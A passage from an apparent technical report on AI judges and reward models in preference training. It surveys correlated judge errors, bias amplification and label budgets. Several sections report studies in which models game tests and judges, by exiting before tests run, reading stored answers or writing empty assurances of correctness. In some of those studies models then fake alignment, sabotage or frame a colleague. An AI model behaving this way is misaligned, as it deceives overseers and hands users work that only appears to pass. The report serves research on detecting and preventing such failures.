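In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how similarity between a judge and the model it grades affects verdicts. Nine judge models marked free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the right answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations ran from 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, though the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the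 questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get better. Errors in the answer keys could explain part of that trend, because strong models would all appear to get those questions wrong. The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, and it measures marks rather than the effects of training on them.

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim report in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) that the errors of ten judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. For $k$ judges whose errors have correlation $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

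$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

which gives about 3.5 for this panel. It can never exceed $1/\rho$, or about 4.8, however many similar judges the developer adds.

Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models from two vendors and found that their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they reasoned at length. This could be due to shared training data, unstated conventions among the human raters, or a tendency of all the judges to read criteria literally, but the study couldn't distinguish between these causes.

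A judge can also pass a trait to the model trained on its labels, even when the trait has nothing to do with the text it grades. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a neutral model wrote number sequences and a copy of it, instructed to love a particular animal, chose between them. Training on the choices moved the first model's stated preference towards that animal, and reversing the labels moved it away. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect. The researchers subtracted a neutral judge's scores before choosing the pairs, which isolates the trait far more cleanly than ordinary preference data would.

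Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed that advantage. Their small Llama and Qwen models wrote invented syllables or numbers and received the judge's full score in a standard reinforcement learning setup. The judge's animal preference transferred to the trained model in 17 of 46 valid experiments. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. Kim and Choi found no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. They also report that a judge's preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers could carry over to the trained model's answers.

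Both experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and relied mainly on the probability the judge assigned to a text, rather than on written verdicts. Their results are a reason to choose a judge from a different model family than the policy, although this would not remove mistakes that models from different companies share.

### When the policy shapes its own labels

Developers usually collect preferences on the policy's own responses, so the policy determines which comparisons the judge sees. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee show how this can go wrong even if every label is reasonable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to link the quality of its answers with an irrelevant word. When a prompt contained "can you", the model gave a good answer that mentioned AI about half the time, and a poor answer that didn't mention it the rest of the time.

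GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the top-ranked response with the bottom-ranked one. In 41% of the pairs, only the top-ranked response mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the bottom-ranked one did. Reinforcement learning and DPO both raised the share of responses that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. Choosing the best of 16 responses raised the share from 20% to 60%.

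GPT-4.1 did not favour the word "AI" itself. When two answers had similar content, it preferred the one without the word 79% of the time. People labelling the same kind of pairs also favoured the responses that mentioned AI: only the winner mentioned it in 36% of pairs, and only the loser in 1.3%. Methods for correcting a judge would have little to correct, because the judge and the exact labels mostly agree. But the data contain few good answers without the word, so a reward model can't tell whether the quality of the answer or the word earned the preference.

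Using someone else's reward model did not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four that scored answers without the word higher when the content was similar. Selecting the best response with any of them still made the word more common, because the policy's good answers contained it. The effect disappeared only when answers with and without the word were equally good. When their quality differed slightly, choosing the best of 16 still raised the share of answers containing the word from 11% to 33%.

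The same procedure amplified nine more serious biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla, and self-preservation. Such data can also affect a model that never had the link. In another test with the word "AI", reinforcement learning with a reward model built from the tainted pairs raised the share from 10% to 21% in an ordinary Qwen model and from 11% to 15% in a Llama model. When the researchers mixed tainted pairs into an ordinary dataset, the bias grew under best-of-$n$ even when only 5% of the pairs were tainted.

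Remedies that reduced the bias also limited the gains in quality. Two reward models built to resist such exploitation kept the word's share below 70%, but the policies trained with them won only 64% and 70% of comparisons with the starting model. With a third, the word's share reached 100% and the policy won more than 90%. Collecting new labels on the improved policy's responses suppressed the bias by the fifth round but also slowed the gains in quality.

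The researchers deliberately created the link between quality and bias, and they say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces one. The experiment shows what happens once the link exists. The effect doesn't require the model to intend anything or know that it is in training.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a related but harmless loop in a real product. It traces the models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward was higher for answers with these words than for answers to the same problem without them. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so they used the word at about 80 times the rate of other responses.

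OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Later models learned from earlier models' outputs. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples that mentioned the creatures, and mentions rose again in that model, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. There is good evidence that the reward helped cause the habit. It is less certain how much the reused outputs contributed, because OpenAI reported finding the examples but did not report a training run without them.

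This bias spread through several releases without anyone hiding it, and mentions of goblins were easy to count once someone suspected the bias. A tendency to overstate confidence or discourage second opinions could spread in the same way and be much harder to search for.

A judge that learns from the policy's outputs can make this worse. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that policies and judges trained together may settle on the same blind spots. They also cite evidence that retraining a reward model on new human feedback can slow overoptimization, so a loop with fresh exact labels may behave quite differently from one without them.

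### Misalignment that follows reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. A coding model might end a program before the tests run so that none of them can fail. The tests are then approximate labels with an extreme bias in favour of that trick. The immediate result is bad code, but several experiments have found that the model's other behaviour can get worse too.

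The best-known result comes from Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic told models about possible hacks, through prompts or synthetic documents, and then trained them on coding tasks from its own production environments, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Models that learned to hack also behaved badly in unrelated tests. The effects included pretending to be aligned, cooperating with malicious goals and sabotage, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues.

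Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. They produced hacking easily, but broad misalignment appeared inconsistently. In the worst of their runs that used only synthetic documents, an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials but averaged 12.8% across all the tests. For GPT-OSS-120B, hacking after hints in the prompt barely increased misalignment.

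Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They used 103 coding problems with wrong test cases, so an honest solution would fail. Misalignment rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to hack. When they told the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, it still hacked, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never hacked.

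In that experiment, both groups trained on the same flawed tests and learned the same tricks, but only one became broadly misaligned. Broad misalignment therefore seems to depend on how the model interprets the behaviour as well as on the reward. In the prompted experiments by Golechha and colleagues, the prompt described the hacks and included an instruction not to use them, so training also rewarded the model for ignoring instructions. That could account for some of the misalignment in those runs.

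The remedy isn't fully reliable either. Jose and Stastny note that the UK team saw no measurable benefit from it. They also tried to give the model the same attitude in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as useful. The model then spoke approvingly of hacking, but after learning to hack, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, so its answers about hacking were a poor guide to the effects of later training.

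*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, reports a narrower effect. As one model in the o3-mini family learned to hack unit tests, it became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a comparison model became less deceptive. These studies make it plausible that a flawed check can worsen a model's behaviour outside the task it grades, but they don't show that every model that cheats on tests is broadly misaligned.

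### The case for AI judges

None of these cases shows that human labels are safer. The clicks behind the GPT-4o update came from people. In the alignment tampering experiment, human labels showed the same pattern as GPT-4.1's and would probably have amplified the bias too. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about facts and code. Paid annotators do have one advantage over users, because the policy usually has no information about individual annotators and so can't tailor its flattery to them.

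A judge can also have more information than the person whose approval counts. In the booking scenario, users could not see that the tool had failed, so they rewarded the lie. The filter model stopped most of the lying, though it was less reliable against subtler tactics. The exact label here is the rating the user would give after learning what happened, and a biased judge may come closer to that than the user's own click.

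A judge is also more consistent. It applies the same instructions to the last of 300,000 pairs as to the first, while a hurried annotator may start to skim. Even careful experts disagree. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's responses to conversations about mental health agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. But a judge's consistency is useful only if the developer has checked the standard it applies on the cases that matter.

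Exact labels may not exist for work that people cannot check, but some evidence suggests that approximate labels can still help. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The strong models improved more on tasks where they differed more from the weaker ones. The researchers measured these gains using answer keys, and a developer without them can't tell an improvement from a mistake the two models share.

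Many tasks fall in between, where experts can check the work but only slowly. If reviewing one pair of long technical reports costs \$500, the \$20,000 budget buys 40 exact labels. That is far too few to correct the judge's bias in more than one or two directions, and a sample that small would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 reports.

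## Monitoring the run, renewing exact labels and stopping

Training moves the policy away from the responses in the audit sample, so the developer has to keep checking the policy with exact labels that are never used in training. A label already used to fit the reward model or the correction is a poor test of either.

### Checking each checkpoint

A practical procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, set aside a random sample of prompts. Don't use them to train the policy or reward model, or to adjust the judge's instructions.
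2. Save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, each time its KL divergence from the reference policy doubles, for example at 1, 2, 4 and 8 nats.
3. At each checkpoint, generate responses to held-back prompts and pair each one with a response from the best earlier checkpoint. Have people and the judge choose between them separately, with the order shuffled.
4. Record the KL divergence, the average proxy reward, and how often people and the judge prefer the newer checkpoint.
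5. Compare the changes. If proxy reward has risen but people prefer the newer checkpoint less than half the time, the run has probably entered overoptimization.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 new exact labels for each new policy to test whether a judge calibrated on the old policy is still right on average. In their experiment, three ordinary policies passed, but a deliberately unhelpful one failed because the calibrated judge overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of these policies had been trained against the judge, which would probably produce subtler errors. With 200 comparisons and a judge that agrees with people 75% of the time, the difference between the judge's win rate and people's has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so passing the test rules out only large errors.

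### How many labels a check needs

Suppose the newer checkpoint has become slightly worse and wins 47% of comparisons with the earlier one. The developer wants a 90% chance of detecting this 3-point fall with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The fall must then equal 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors, which gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96+1.28)^2 \times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}920$$

These labels cost \$14,600, almost three quarters of the running budget, for a single check. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the general rule for the number of labels as $2.63/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance from 50%. Testing only for a fall and accepting an 80% chance of detection reduces the number to about 1,720, or \$8,600.

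| Exact labels | Cost | Fall detected 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | \$500 | 16 points |
| 200 | \$1,000 | 11.5 points |
| 400 | \$2,000 | 8.1 points |
| 800 | \$4,000 | 5.7 points |
| 2,920 | \$14,600 | 3.0 points |

Comparing each checkpoint with the reference policy and subtracting one win rate from the other would take many more labels, because both win rates are noisy. Detecting a fall from 60% to 57% this way takes about 5,660 labels per checkpoint.

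Using the judge's verdicts as a control variate could reduce 2,920 labels to about 1,870 if the verdicts have a correlation of 0.6 with the exact labels. But that correlation may shrink as the policy learns to exploit the judge, so the saving is least reliable when the developer most needs it. Lee proves that when a difference is spread evenly across prompt types, no way of allocating prompts among those types does substantially better than proportional sampling.

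Small checks can therefore detect a collapse but can't locate the peak. In the quality–length model, moving from the peak at 5.2 nats to 10 nats lowers the average true reward by 0.2, but the later policy wins about 49% of comparisons with the earlier one. Much of the loss comes from a few extremely long answers, and a comparison doesn't record how badly an answer lost. At 21 nats, where the gain has disappeared entirely, the policy wins only about 39%, and 200 labels would usually be enough to detect that.

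The developer can save labels by running the test as labels arrive and stopping once the result is clear, provided that the test accounts for repeated looks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applied this idea to benchmarks and found that comparing models less than 1.2 points apart typically required the full dataset. Treating models within 2 points of each other as equivalent substantially reduced the number of examples needed for near-ties.

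### Why old labels lose force

Reweighting the existing audit labels to the current policy, as debiased identity preference optimization does, would be cheaper than buying new ones, but a few responses would soon receive nearly all the weight.

Suppose a feature $z$ of the responses follows a standard normal distribution under the reference policy, and training moves its mean to $m$ without changing its spread. The KL divergence is $K = m^2/2$, and the weight on an old response is the ratio of the two densities:

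$$w(z) = \frac{e^{-(z-m)^2/2}}{e^{-z^2/2}} = e^{mz-m^2/2}$$

The effective number of labels is the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx n\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[w]^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}$$

The weights average to 1. For a standard normal variable, $\mathbb{E}[e^{az}] = e^{a^2/2}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = e^{-m^2}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{2mz}] = e^{-m^2}e^{2m^2} = e^{m^2} = e^{2K}$$

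and therefore $n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,e^{-2K}$. After 2 nats, 1,000 labels are worth about 18.

This formula applies when one response in each pair should represent the current policy and the other the reference policy. Retraining a reward model on pairs from the current policy requires reweighting both responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the pair's weight is the product of the two ratios. In the Gaussian model, this doubles the exponent.

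| KL divergence (nats) | One response reweighted | Both responses reweighted | Upper limit for one response, any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 368 | 135 | 607 |
| 1 | 135 | 18 | 368 |
| 2 | 18 | under 1 | 135 |
| 5.2 | under 1 | under 1 | 6 |

The table starts from 1,000 labels. A figure under 1 means a single label would typically dominate the estimate. The last column, $n\,e^{-K}$, follows from an inequality in *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020). A policy reaches this limit if it drops some of the reference policy's responses and raises the probability of the others by the same factor.

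The Gaussian formula can be too pessimistic. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of samples needed is often closer to $e^{K}$ than the variance suggests. Best-of-$n$ also stays closer to the upper limit. At 2 nats, the equivalent of choosing the best of about 19 responses, 1,000 labels would still be worth about 100. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports that the effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts to 25 when choosing the best of 256 responses, or about 4.5 nats.

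The measured decay is severe for ordinary changes of policy. Landesberg and Narayan reweighted responses to 4,961 prompts and found an effective sample of less than 1% for each of three changed policies. Even a copy of the original model kept only 26%, apparently because the recomputed probabilities were unreliable. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample above 80%, but the reweighted estimates ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time. Smoothing can't supply information about responses that the old policy rarely wrote. Scoring new responses with the calibrated judge ranked the pairs correctly 94% of the time.

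### What clipping costs

The simplest way to control the weights is to clip them, replacing every weight above some limit with that limit. In the Gaussian model at 2 nats, clipping at 10 raises the effective sample size from 18 to about 154. But responses with weights above 10 make up 44% of the current policy's output and, after clipping and rescaling, only 22% of the estimate.

Suppose people prefer these responses to the reference policy's 40% of the time and prefer the policy's other responses 60% of the time. The true win rate is 51.2%, but the clipped estimate converges to 55.6%. More old labels reduce the noise but leave this 4.4-point error, which is larger than the 3-point fall the developer wanted to detect. The estimate is too high because clipping gives too little weight to the kinds of response whose probability training has raised most.

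Clipping can still help when only a few weights are extreme. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested such a case, and clipping reduced the median error from 0.111 to 0.090. It did not help when many weights were moderately large, because the old data covered the new choices too poorly.

In the Gaussian model, the policy can move at most $\tfrac12\log(n/n_{\text{eff}})$ nats before fewer than $n_{\text{eff}}$ of the $n$ old labels remain effective. Keeping 200 effective labels out of 1,000 allows a move of 0.8 nats, or 0.4 if both responses need reweighting. Beyond roughly 1 nat, checks need new labels on current outputs. Old labels remain useful for training if the reward model has the right form, since the weight people give to accuracy can be the same under the old and current policies. But if the model omits, say, people's dislike of extreme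 length, the old labels may contain too few examples to reveal the mistake.

### Smaller budgets and early stopping

A smaller KL budget limits the damage from any bias and requires no new labels, but it also gives up real improvement. Stopping the quality–length example at 1 nat captures about two thirds of the best possible gain. Ackermann and colleagues improved the gold reward by tuning the KL penalty for ordinary reinforcement learning, but their own method, which repeatedly retrains the reward model on reweighted old labels, improved it more. On summaries, their method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%.

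Reweighting probably explains little of that gain, because the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, and in a single-run comparison that change alone produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained.

Early stopping sets the KL budget based on monitoring during the run. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that, for Llama 2 7B with GPT-4 as the judge, stopping when a detector found signs of reward hacking worked better than a KL penalty.

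*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler rule that stops training after a held-out score falls twice in a row. In their simulator, it caught 99% of overoptimizing runs and stopped 1.5% of healthy ones. A rule based only on training loss caught 38% of overoptimizing runs. Checking the score after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned compute, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%.

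The low false alarm rate depends on healthy runs continuing to improve. If quality stays level and each reading has independent noise, six readings contain two consecutive falls about half the time. Stopping on a plateau does little harm, but such a stop doesn't prove overoptimization.

### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

An ensemble averages several reward models or judges, so errors that differ between them partly cancel. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but that several real hacks remain. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found the same weakness with newer models. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, rewarding answers that judge models rated as correct. With one judge, accuracy rose above 90% but collapsed when training continued far beyond that point. Averaging four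 judges made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. The policy had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was correct, and most of the judges accepted them.

Showing the judge the right answer on 10% of prompts kept accuracy stable, and showing it on 1% prevented the collapse, with only slight deterioration. This is encouraging evidence for mixing in a few exact labels, although a correct number is a much clearer signal than one person's preference. For 300,000 comparisons, 1% would be 3,000 exact labels, which would cost \$15,000, as much as all the judge labels.

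A pessimistic reward takes the lowest score in the ensemble instead of the average. Suppose several reward models give length a weight between 0.5 and 0.7 in the quality–length example. For long answers, the lowest score uses a weight of 0.5, which moves the peak from 5.2 to about 10 nats and raises the best gain from 1.39 to about 2. But every model still overrates length, so true reward eventually falls. *Helping or Herding?* makes the related point that methods that are pessimistic about the limited number of labels don't cover errors from shared pretraining.

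### Renewing the labels

New exact labels on current outputs can correct an error that all the reward models share. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers then retrained a much smaller reward model and the policy.

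Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the newest one. Restarting each round from the reference policy was the most reliable choice, while runs that continued from the latest policy often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Pessimism worked much better with the larger of two reward models, and by the fourth round it came close to matching pooled labels.

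This is the best evidence here for renewal, but it used only exact labels. At \$5 each, four rounds of 1,000 labels would use the entire \$20,000. Retraining on new judge labels would be cheaper, but the reward model would learn the judge's existing bias on the new outputs. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts a reward model to current outputs without new preference labels, which sped up training in its tests. That may help the model recognize familiar qualities in new text, but it can't show whether people dislike something new.

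### Checks that can overrule the judge

Where a rule can test part of the task, it should be able to reject an output that the judge scores highly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes such rules in systems that automatically rewrite prompts for contract review and code assessment. In one test, agents scored 100% by reading stored answers, and the score fell to 68.1% when they lost access to files. In another, adding vocabulary that the judge rewards raised the score for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent better at finding defects.

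In about 50 rounds, these systems blocked or reversed 13 changes, six of them because the pass rate had dropped. Wahi also plants test cases that an agent can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. This field report has no control group, and its systems rewrite prompts rather than train a model's weights, but preference training can use the same precautions. Code can run in a sealed environment, and a program can check length limits, output language and whether cited sources exist.

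These checks remove some of the ways to exploit the judge, and held-back human comparisons can reveal others.

### A plan for \$20,000

The plan assumes the earlier example, in which a reward model has 50 directions, all of the judge's bias lies in five known ones, and the judge agrees with people 75% of the time. The plan covers labels but not compute.

| Use | Exact labels | Judge labels | Cost |
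|---|---|---|---|
| Audit on the reference policy | 400 | 400 | \$2,020 |
| Training | 1,000 | 60,000 | \$8,000 |
| Four held-back checks of 200 pairs | 800 | 800 | \$4,040 |
| Final check | 400 | 400 | \$2,020 |
| Reserve for renewal | 700 | 8,400 | \$3,920 |
| **Total** | **3,300** | **70,000** | **\$20,000** |

The developer names the five features before looking at the audit, then uses the audit and training labels to correct them. The typical error is about 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 if the allocation formula divided the whole budget between training labels. The error is higher because part of the budget goes to the checks and the reserve.

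The checks take place at 1, 2, 4 and 8 nats. Under the scaling law for KL budgets, a few thousand exact labels would support about this much optimization, but the law doesn't account for a biased judge. People also flag any response they consider harmful. If training has raised a rare harm to 1.5% of responses, a check of 200 new responses has a 95% chance of including at least one example.

| Observation | Decision |
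|---|---|
| In the audit, the judge's errors follow features outside the five, and new instructions don't help | Drop the judge and buy exact labels |
| The newer checkpoint wins at least 89 of 200 comparisons, and the judge's win rate is within 10 points of people's | Continue |
| It wins at least 89, but the judge's win rate is more than 10 points higher than people's | Pause and buy the 700 renewal labels on current outputs |
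| It wins 88 or fewer | Stop, go back to the best earlier checkpoint, and consider renewal |
| After renewal, the gap is still above 10 points | Drop the judge and train briefly on the 2,100 exact labels available for training |
| A serious harm appears, or a deterministic check finds cheating | Stop immediately, whatever the win rates |

If the two checkpoints are equally good, the limit of 88 wins gives a false alarm about 5% of the time, and the chance of at least one false alarm in four checks is about 19%. The limit detects a fall in the win rate to 39% about 94% of the time, but a fall to 47% only 22% of the time. A judge that is merely more decisive than people can also produce a 10-point gap, so the developer should read the disagreements before paying for new exact labels.

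After renewal, the developer pools the old and new labels, refits the correction and restarts from the reference policy, using the remaining checks for the second run. If the trouble appears only at the fourth check, no checks are left for another run, so it is safer to keep an earlier checkpoint. An unused reserve can add 700 labels to the final check, which reduces the smallest difference it can reliably detect from 8.1 to about 4.9 points.

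The final check compares the chosen checkpoint with the reference policy on prompts that were not used to choose it. New prompts are needed because, if four equally good checkpoints were each scored on 200 labels, the best score would overstate the true win rate by about 3.6 points on average. With 400 labels, the developer releases the policy only if it wins at least 220 comparisons, or 55%, which is two standard errors above an even split.

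The error rates and sample sizes follow from theory if the labels are independent. The other choices are matters of judgement: which five features to correct, when to check, how much to keep for renewal, the 10-point limit, and spending 30% of the budget on held-back checks. A developer of a writing assistant could reasonably spend less on these checks, while a developer of a medical assistant should spend more and buy a separate set of difficult test cases.
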